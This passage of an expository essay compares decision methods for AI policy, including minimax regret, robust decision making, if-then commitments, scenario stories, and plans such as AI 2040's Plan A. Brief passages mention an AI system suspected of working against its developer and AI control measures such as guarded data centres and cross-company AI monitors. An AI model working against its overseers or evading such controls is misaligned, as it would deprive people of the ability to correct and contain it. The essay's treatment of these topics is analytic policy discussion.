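A policy's *regret* in a future is the gap between its score and the best score of any listed policy in that future. In the take-off future the best score is 4, so the regret of having no new measures is 4 − (−10) = 14. Strict limits do worst in the slow future, where they score 7 points less than having no new measures. Flexible rules are never more than 2 points behind the best policy. The *minimax regret* rule, which comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, without estimating how likely each future is. Here that policy is flexible rules.

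Someone who is willing to use probabilities can check this choice. If the continued future has a 30 per cent chance and take-off has a chance of *p*, the slow future has a chance of 0.7 − *p*, and the expected scores are:

- No new measures: 7.1 − 18*p*
- Flexible rules: 6 − 4*p*
- Strict limits now: 1.6 + 3*p*

Flexible rules have the highest expected score when the chance of take-off is between about 8 and 63 per cent. Two officials who put it at 10 and 60 per cent should therefore choose the same policy, despite their very different views of AI. Officials need only a rough estimate of the probability, but they do need one, because an official who puts it at 5 per cent should prefer no new measures.

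The calculation also assumes that the choice of policy does not affect which future arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that forecasts often leave out this effect. An official may know that an event has a 20 per cent chance without knowing whether a particular action would change that chance. At a 7 per cent chance of take-off, for example, having no new measures scores 5.84 and flexible rules score 5.72. But if the rules themselves cut the chance to 3 per cent, their score rises to 5.88, which makes them the better choice.

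### Searching thousands of futures

Real problems have more than three possible futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out *robust decision making*, a method that uses a computer to examine hundreds to millions of futures. They designed it for deep uncertainty, which in their definition includes disagreement about how to value outcomes as well as about probabilities.

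Analysts first list the possible policies, the uncertain facts, and the measures of success that different people care about. A simple model then works out how each policy would perform in each future. For policy *j* in future *f*, judged by measure *m*, the regret is

R_m(j, f) = max P_m(k, f) − P_m(j, f)

where P_m is performance and the maximum is over every listed policy *k*. The analysts pick a policy whose regret is usually small, and have the computer search for the futures in which it does worst. They use what they find to design a better policy, and then search again.

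Lempert and colleagues tested policies against many futures of economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, in a world divided into a rich North and a poor South. They began with 16 fixed policies, each speeding up the shift to cleaner production by a set amount in each region. Each policy failed badly on at least one of four measures of human welfare in a wide range of futures. Mild policies were too weak where the environment was fragile, and a crash programme was wasteful where the problem would have largely gone away without it.

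A policy with a target did better. It did whatever was necessary to stop pollution per unit of output from rising, and it looked robust until the computer search found a future in which cleaner production in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. Meeting the target in that future wrecked the Southern economy, so Lempert and colleagues added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost went above 1 per cent of output.

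Lempert and colleagues tested the safety-valve policy in 2,278 futures, and it had high regret in 51 of them. The best alternative in those 51 was a policy that kept to looser targets whatever they cost. They calculated that switching to that alternative would be justified only if each of the 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 would then have a combined chance of about 18 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely.

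In standard decision analysis, experts estimate many probabilities at the start, and analysts use them to calculate the best policy. Analysts using robust decision making leave probabilities until the end, when decision-makers may have only one question about them left to answer. This is an advantage when experts cannot agree, because many of their disagreements turn out not to affect the choice.

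Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration used a simple model, that RAND staff stood in for the people who would really have had a say, and that the results were not meant as policy advice. A policy with low regret can also still lead to a bad outcome. In the safety valve's worst future, even the best of the listed policies left people worse off, so the useful response was to look for new policies, though the model could not represent some obvious ones, such as better public health.

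### Policies that change course

The safety-valve policy did well because it could respond to events. *Adaptive pathways* extend this idea to a plan with several stages. Planners work out in advance which policy could follow which, what would make them switch, and which early steps would rule out later ones. A coastal city might raise its sea walls now and keep land free for a tidal barrier, which it would build only if the sea rose past a certain level. According to Mengesha and colleagues, planning of this general kind has shaped flood protection in the Netherlands and defence planning in the United States.

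In the invented example, the government could start with no new measures and bring in strict limits if an indicator reached a trigger point. Suppose the trigger works in time in 80 per cent of take-offs. The policy scores 2 instead of 4 in those cases, because the limits start late. In the other 20 per cent, the government misses the take-off and the policy scores −10. Each of the other two futures has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, in which case the policy gets the score for strict limits. The expected scores for waiting are 7.3 in the slow future, 4.8 in the continued one and −0.4 in take-off.

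With the probability of the continued future still at 30 per cent, waiting is now better than all three fixed policies if the chance of take-off is between about 5 and 15 per cent. But if the trigger works in only half of take-offs, waiting is never the best choice. The value of an adaptive policy therefore depends on how reliable its warning system is, and AI indicators can saturate, mislead or remain secret, as the earlier section on indicators described.

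AI companies already use a simple version of this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises, for example, to tighten security and monitoring if it finds that a model can give novices meaningful help with building a biological or chemical weapon. A company can make such a promise without predicting when a model will reach that level.

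The approach fails if nobody has set a trigger for the danger that arrives. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a difficult hacking test in two of ten attempts and crossed the company's threshold for cyber risk, so OpenAI added safeguards and limited access to some abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so the result triggered nothing under its policy. A company without a threshold can still take precautions, but it has not committed to taking them.

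Some triggers also need replacing as technology changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments plan from the start to revise their threshold values and the measures used. Someone must also be ready to act when a trigger is reached. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers need the resources to act early and quickly expand their response. In the example, a government that reached its trigger and then spent a year drafting a law would score much closer to −10 than to 2.

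### Whether anyone can do without probabilities

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) titled their summary of the method *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Decision-makers still have some need for probabilities, although the title could suggest otherwise.

Choosing which futures to include already gives them weight. If the government leaves take-off out of the table, the largest regrets become 1 for no new measures, 2 for flexible rules and 7 for strict limits, so no new measures becomes the best choice under minimax regret. Leaving take-off out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Once take-off is in the table, minimax regret gives the same answer whether its probability is one in two or one in a million.

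Mengesha and colleagues point out that American emergency planners skewed their list of the abilities the country needed by basing it on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. Their own study covers four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they define three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They say they don't weight the scenarios, but they rank government abilities by the share of scenarios in which each is useful, which gives every scenario equal weight. They also chose the more severe scenario when several fitted a combination.

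Defenders of these methods accept that the selection matters. Mengesha and colleagues reply that bias may be unavoidable, so analysts should settle on the features in advance and disclose them. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one, which people can remove later if it affects the result. This is good advice for finding a policy's weak points, but it is risky for someone who applies minimax regret mechanically, because a single far-fetched future can then determine which policy is chosen.

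Regret also depends on which policies are on the list, so an official who wanted strict limits could get them by proposing something more extreme. Suppose the list gains a complete halt to AI development, which scores −10 in the slow future, −5 in the continued one and 12 in take-off. The best score in take-off is now 12, which raises the largest regret of flexible rules from 2 to 10 and that of strict limits from 7 to 8. The halt's own largest regret is 18, so strict limits are now the minimax-regret choice, even though the scores of strict limits and flexible rules have not changed.

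Lempert and colleagues list several faults that Savage described in his own rule, including that people can manipulate the result and that a view counts the same whether one person holds it or a thousand do. They reply that they do not apply the rule mechanically. They look for policies with small regret in many futures and treat a large regret as a reason to look more closely. In the example, proposing a halt showed that flexible rules fall well short of what is possible in a take-off. The government could respond by designing rules that allow a halt in an emergency. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on people's judgement about when to stop adding policies.

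The most serious difficulty arises when one future matters far more than the others. A policy that hedges does worse in ordinary futures in exchange for protection in the dangerous one, which makes sense only if the protection works. Suppose take-off is a catastrophe that only strict limits prevent, so that no new measures and flexible rules both score −100 there. If the continued future has a 30 per cent chance, flexible rules are never the best policy, and they are the worst of the three whenever the chance of take-off is between about 4 and 55 per cent. In that range, their expected loss relative to no new measures in the slow future outweighs their expected gain in the continued one, and they do no better in a take-off.

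Minimax regret avoids this mistake. In the altered table it chooses strict limits, whose largest regret is 7, compared with 104 for each of the other policies. But it would still choose them if the chance of take-off were one in a thousand, even though doing nothing would then have an expected score of about 7 and strict limits about 1.6. The better choice depends on whether that chance is above or below about 5 per cent, so the government has to estimate it. The last step of Lempert and colleagues' method is designed to find such thresholds, so the method is better for finding out which probabilities matter than for making decisions without them.

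Mengesha and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of rule may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. They rated government abilities under five rules, including one that favoured abilities likely to help without causing serious harm and one that considered only the worst crises. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that held up, a government could begin work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the order changed sharply under a rule that counted only abilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use ranked first with 32 per cent. The study was a small pilot in which the researchers rated 13 of 65 abilities themselves, at most twice each, and they treat the ranking as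 tentative.

### Writing a story in which the policy works

Scores don't show the steps by which a policy is supposed to succeed. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo propose a test that does. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking "what happens next?" at every step. The writer should also ask whether everyone in the story has already done what best serves their own interests, and if not, why not.

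Some proposals fail as soon as someone tries to write them as a story, because they contain no plan. For a call for "democratic" development of AGI, the writer has to invent who votes, on what, and what happens if a company ignores the result. Other proposals stop too soon. If the plan is for the United States to reach AGI before China, the writer still has to decide what the American government does with its lead during the year before China catches up.

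Writing a story about a policy can expose a bad comparison with the past. Retraining programmes fit a story about earlier kinds of automation, where displaced workers move into new jobs. In a story about AGI, the writer has to name jobs that AI can't also do and say how long they will last once AI researchers start working on robots.

Turner and Kokotajlo changed one of their own plans because of this test. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it, and this changed what they thought governments should do now.

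Turner and Kokotajlo's most debatable example is legal liability for AI companies. They argue that the threat of lawsuits would hardly affect the decision at the turning point of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain must choose whether to keep using a system it suspects of working against it, with a Chinese rival two months behind. Supporters of liability can answer that it is meant for a different future, in which the main danger is people misusing AI and the courts still work. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this answer and say the two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible.

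A skilled writer can invent a success story for almost any policy, so passing the test does not show that a policy is good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the story to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. The client should ask for one, but a blueprint alone is not enough to win the contract. Failing the test is more informative, provided the writer understands the policy and has really tried.

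Turner and Kokotajlo also warn that writing a detailed story can make its author too confident in it, because detail makes a scenario seem likely. They consider this perhaps the method's biggest risk. Their remedy is to write several stories with different starting conditions and prefer policies that work in most of them, which is again a form of stress-testing. Another remedy would be to let an opponent of the policy write some of the next steps, who might ask, for example, what happens if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator.

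### How the British government uses its scenarios

The UK government's GO-Science has built a set of AI scenarios from key uncertainties. It asks departments to consider how a policy would perform in each scenario and how they would have to change it to reach the same goal. Departments can also use the scenarios to test existing plans against sudden shocks, prepare for emergencies and look for early warnings.

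GO-Science wants the scenarios to be a shared starting point so that, for example, the health and defence departments do not plan for incompatible futures. Because the scenarios are deliberately broad, GO-Science encourages each policy team to write more detailed versions for its own field. The Department of Health and Social Care did something like this when it kept the faster scenarios and dropped the slower ones. Dropping slower scenarios can make strong measures look much safer. In the invented table, removing the slow future would reduce the largest regret of strict limits from 7 to 3, though flexible rules would still be the choice.

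But if every department tests its plans against the same five scenarios, they will all be unprepared for the futures those scenarios omit, such as a take-off in which the most capable AI is freely available.

The scenarios can also cover risks that the government's other planning leaves out. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the National Security Risk Assessment requires an estimate of likelihood, and excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. But they object that the British scenarios describe possible worlds without working out what the government would need to be able to do in them. Their own method is meant to supply that step. They found that every crisis in their collection could occur in at least two of the five British scenarios, though most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

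GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find them useful, but comparing decisions made with and without the scenarios would give stronger evidence of their value.

### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. But in 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts. It is hard to tell what caused the difference, because only the 1996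 experiment had a control group and the business students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting. In the third experiment, from 2013, students who used scenarios were less influenced by how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops with people who plan or use transport in the United States, including company heads and government planners. Each participant first said which investments, such as roads, railways and ports, the host agency should make over the next 30 years. In the morning, each participant joined a group that judged the investments under one scenario. In the afternoon, they compared the results from all the scenarios. They answered the same questions after each stage.

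| Workshop | Judgements compared | Main result after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343 | 55% changed, with no clear overall change in confidence |
| Ocean port | 285 | 69% changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | 351 | Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

So the exercise changed many individual judgements but left average confidence almost the same. Judgements tended to move in the direction suggested by the scenario that people had read. When participants at the port changed their minds after the morning session about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were against. People who had been certain at the start were about half as likely to change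 their judgement as the average participant.

One reason to plan with more than one scenario is that a person who reads only the Slow Burn scenario may come to favour policies that suit it, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Brookings (2020) similarly warns that anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts all later ones, is more likely when planners use a single scenario.

The shift toward flexible options is the result most relevant to robust policy, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The 351 judgements are not independent, because they came from 27 people who each answered 13 questions. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies were using them for real planning. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. It is also not yet known whether the flexible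 choices were better. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios may work differently in companies that use them continually.

A much larger experiment measured accuracy instead. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. The 1,593 participants in this part of the tournament's first year then forecast world events. Scenario training improved their accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Among people working alone, the average error score in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

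Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that learning to think in scenarios has any benefit. However, the scenario training also taught people to use decision trees and to keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100 per cent, so imagining different futures may not have caused all the improvement. The questions typically stayed open for about three months and nobody had to choose a policy, so the result is only indirect evidence about plans for the next thirty years.

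Evidence about real organisations is weaker still. A 2001 study that Phadnis and colleagues cite found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits. But successful firms may have more time and money to spend on scenarios.

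## Choosing a state of society to aim for

Stress-testing a policy means examining how it would fare in many futures. Some researchers instead start with a future they want and look for a way to reach it. They need an account of what makes a future good, as well as a model of how the world changes.

### A waystation instead of a destination

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state called *viatopia*, in which society is on course for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future is like. He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground so that they are better placed to find out where they should end up.

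MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism and piecemeal reform. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it. He objects that earlier generations were confident in ideals that their descendants found obviously wrong, and he expects our descendants to judge our ideals the same way. Piecemeal reformers deal with the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it "protopianism". MacAskill likes much about it, but thinks it gives people no way to set priorities when AI causes many large problems at once.

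MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people would work out what kind of society is best. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia.

MacAskill draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar goods, and adds some conditions that would help a society guide its own future.

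| Useful whatever a society aims for | Needed for steering well |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Many futures still possible |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | People able and willing to reflect on their values |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Debate in which better arguments win over time |
| Ability to gain from trade | Decisions that help people achieve what they value |
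| Very low risk of catastrophe | Structures that nobody can easily overturn |

The reasoning resembles the case for robust policies, except that the goods have to be useful across many aims rather than many futures. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the details to later essays.

### Conflicts among the goods

Some of the goods conflict. Knowledge of biology helps people cure diseases but also make weapons, so more of it can increase the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's list includes both abundance and low risk but doesn't weight them, so it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI for its benefits or slow it down for safety. He makes the same criticism of piecemeal reform.

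The goods are not useful for every aim. A community that values a simple rural life might see advanced technology as a threat even if it could refuse to use it, because its neighbours would still use it. And a tyranny could have everything in the left-hand column. Whether a society is on track therefore depends mainly on the items in the right-hand column, which people are more likely to dispute.

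The sharpest conflict is between stability and keeping options open. Suppose a society wants 200 years to decide what to do with the future. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown each year, it has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent. But institutions strong enough to keep the risk that low might also be strong enough to refuse to step aside afterwards, which would make a temporary arrangement permanent. A time limit helps only if somebody can enforce it against those institutions.

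Protecting some options also removes others. When the AI Futures Project announced its plan for AI, one reader asked what would stop people from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful to a belief for ever. A reply raised the possibility of global rules on permanent commitments. Such rules would protect believers' freedom to change their minds, but would forbid the life of permanent faith that some of them want. A society that enforced the rules for ever wouldn't be neutral, because it would have locked in openness as a value. This would still be a milder lock-in than a fixed creed, since people could live by almost any creed.

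It is also hard to know who could judge whether a society is on track, because the definition depends on a future that nobody can yet describe. People can check the conditions in the table, but they might wrongly conclude that their society meets them if AI systems had persuaded everyone that the better arguments were winning. A partial solution would be to ask groups with very different ideals whether each could still reach its own. Nobody would need to know which ideal was best, but somebody would still have to decide whose objections counted, because a group that wanted to dominate the others would always object.

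### AI 2040: Plan A

Unlike MacAskill's essay, *AI 2040* gives a year-by-year timetable. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. The group presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

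| Period in the story | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | AI dominates the US presidential election, and the winner seeks a deal with China |
| After the deal | The two governments control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AI under a limit that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts, and these AI systems work on alignment |
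| About 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives four principles behind the plan. Governments should ban rapid intelligence explosions. Companies should publish nearly everything about how they train AI. Several companies in several countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. Progress should be reversible, so nobody gains by breaking the deal. If the deal lasts for years, the world may have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, which would make a new race much faster. The United States would therefore build its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China in places such as Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

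Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains the timing in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Agreements also break down. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and Alexander says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Eventually, better chips and algorithms would let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent.

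During the pause, safety depends mainly on *control*: keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. The systems stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies monitor them. Alexander accepts that this would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes first.

Life would still change very quickly. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Output could double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs. Everyone would receive a dividend, which rises in the story from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

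The pause has much in common with viatopia. It combines abundance with a lower risk of war, and it can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The handover around 2040, by contrast, may be impossible to undo. Alexander argues in its favour that a trustworthy AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders went on making ordinary policy. But if people were wrong to trust the AI, they would have given up their means of correcting the mistake.

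### How likely the plan is, and whether that matters

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent, and about a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. These lower estimates may not count similar plans. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and Lawfare notes that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

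A low probability would be a serious fault in a forecast but matters less in a recommendation. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 55 per cent without the plan and 15 per cent with it. Campaigning that raises the plan's chance of adoption from 10 to 12 per cent would then reduce the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. That could be well worth the effort, unless the campaign displaced a better plan or a failed deal left the world worse off than no deal.

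Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. Alexander openly assumes that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country follows its own interests. This makes sense in advice to an American president, since any recommendation assumes that somebody follows it. But the deal must last through several presidencies, and the story works only if all of those presidents are wise.

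It is also uncertain whether China would agree. The plan assumes China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, estimates the American lead at perhaps eight months and questions whether China's leaders would see that gap as fatal. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Another reader pointed out that a deal could make Chinese citizens richer while weakening the leaders who would have to sign it. The answer was that those leaders might lose far more if the United States won.

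### Disputes, privacy and a full shutdown

The online critique's strongest point is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. Governments would hesitate to put much of their economies within a rival's reach if disputes were settled this way. Violations would also be harder to confirm than a missile launch, which shows up on radar. Experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run had broken the rules.

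Kokotajlo answered that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better one. In an interview excerpt that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he likened the deal more to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, than to a treaty that the two sides sign and take home. That alliance shows that rivals can work together closely without trust, but it broke down soon after the war, which is less encouraging for a deal that has to last ten years.

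The critique also warns about surveillance. Under the plan, only a small pool of computing power would come with a full guarantee that nobody stored users' conversations. The largest pool, about a million times bigger, would have no such guarantee. If nearly all business and politics ran through AI, governments could read almost anything. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing power were private, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. He conceded that governments could adopt the inspections and drop the privacy rules.

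Other critics think the plan doesn't go far enough. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares would prefer a full shutdown, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce the evidence needed to persuade leaders to choose one.

One reader proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a new race could not begin for 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then have a much larger advantage over everyone else. The choice depends largely on whether time alone would make the world better prepared, which would favour a shutdown, or whether the extra time is useful mainly because expert-level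 AI can work on alignment, which would favour Plan A.

Kokotajlo has revised one part of the plan and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. To people who doubt that superintelligence is close, the plan demands large sacrifices to address a distant problem, and Mowshowitz agrees that they should oppose it.

### Counting steps to the Hope attractor

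The Cascade Institute wants society to reach the Hope attractor of its Polycrisis Core Model, a state with strong democracy, little violence and clean energy. Its team is looking for a state of the world that people could reach by 2040 and from which the model's own forces lead to Hope.

Homer-Dixon describes a route in two stages. People must first act deliberately to move the model's present world to one of the starting points in Hope's basin, because it would otherwise drift towards the Deterioration attractor. The links between the economy, politics, energy and other systems should then carry it the rest of the way to Hope. The August 2026 slides base a set of priorities up to 2040 on one of these starting points, labelled HA4-7.

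The team measures distance by counting steps between the states of each descriptor, and the count can depend on direction. For example, an economy can fall from guided growth to unmanaged failure in one step but needs two to return, because it must pass through low growth. In April, Homer-Dixon reported that one starting point was only four steps from the present world, two material and two social.

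The count of four steps does not show how hard each one is. Reducing expected warming from between 2.5 and 4 °C to below 2.5 °C counts as one step, and so does moving the world's transport systems from "fit for now" to "fit for the future". Homer-Dixon gives a similar warning about a separate chart of wellbeing, where distance does not show how difficult it would be to reach Hope.

Another difficulty is that a change can reverse before the rest of society adjusts to it. In the small matrix from the section on cross-impact balance, suppose the world has settled at (B, A, A) and people want to reach (A, A, C). They need only move Descriptor 3 from A to C. This puts the world at (B, A, C), which leads to (A, A, C) without further intervention if the most inconsistent descriptor changes first. But if Descriptor 3 reacts faster than Descriptor 1, it returns to A. People would then have to hold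 Descriptor 3 at C until Descriptor 1 had moved.

The same could happen on the way to Hope. If the four steps involve four different descriptors, they could be taken in 24 different orders, and an early gain might be lost before the others were in place. Homer-Dixon also stresses sequencing. A more useful measure of distance would include the resources each step requires, the opposition to it and how long people must sustain it. It would also need to name who would take each step, because descriptors such as "world order" don't identify them.

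Cascade's target and Plan A share the date 2040 but very little else. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives that year, which is also Cascade's target year for self-reinforcing change to take over. Cascade's model has no state for superintelligence, so if both timetables held, the scores that are supposed to carry the world to Hope would probably be out of date by the time they were needed.

### Whether publishing a future changes it

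A published scenario can help bring about what it describes if people's choices depend on what they expect others to do. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or hold back on AI. Racing is worth 4 to a government whatever the other does. Holding back is worth 10 if the other also holds back and 0 if the other races. A government should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same.

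If both governments put that chance at 30 per cent, a convincing story of cooperation that raised it to 50 would produce cooperation. A story that made a race seem inevitable could do the reverse. But a rise from 10 to 30 per cent would change nothing, so a story matters most when expectations are already near the threshold.

If racing against a rival who holds back is worth 12, a government does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, and a story alone cannot change that. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that this is the real situation, because each country could gain power by secretly building stronger AI than the deal allowed. The plan tries to remove that gain through inspections and the threat of destroying data centres. If the reader is right, the plan's influence will depend more on whether governments believe those measures will work than on whether they find the story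 inspiring.

Critics of *AI 2040* worry that it reinforces the idea of a race with China. Mowshowitz dislikes the idea too, but replies that people in Washington already think this way and would dismiss a scenario that ignored it. Publishing the plan could also weaken it, because governments that expect a deal would have a reason to hide chips before they sign.

Most people will know a scenario only from short summaries. Mowshowitz expected the debate to focus on a few ideas, such as slowing AI down and making a deal with China, and Axios' *First look* reduced the advice to "slow everything down". Readers might therefore help bring about a slowdown without the transparency meant to make it safe. Richard Ngo, who advised on the plan, wanted to remove the dates so that people would not fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz thinks critics would have mocked a plan without dates.

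There is little direct evidence that such scenarios change events. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, but this does not show that it had any influence. By July 2026 the Trump administration had begun to take AI safety more seriously, but the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model explain this at least as well. At the workshop at an American port, people's judgements tended to move towards the scenario they had read, which makes some influence plausible. The workshop did not test whether they expected other people to change as well, and self-fulfilling scenarios depend on that expectation.

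Homer-Dixon hopes that the Hope attractor will give people a reason to act. It might instead encourage them to relax once they believe that self-reinforcing forces will complete the change. The Polycrisis Core Model cannot show which would happen, because none of its descriptors represents what people believe about the future.

Alexander argues that Plan A is worth publishing even if it persuades no one immediately. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, when people who already have a plausible plan have the advantage. An AI crisis would test this, particularly if officials had recorded beforehand which measures they were considering. Researchers could then see whether officials later turned to measures they had first encountered in the plan.
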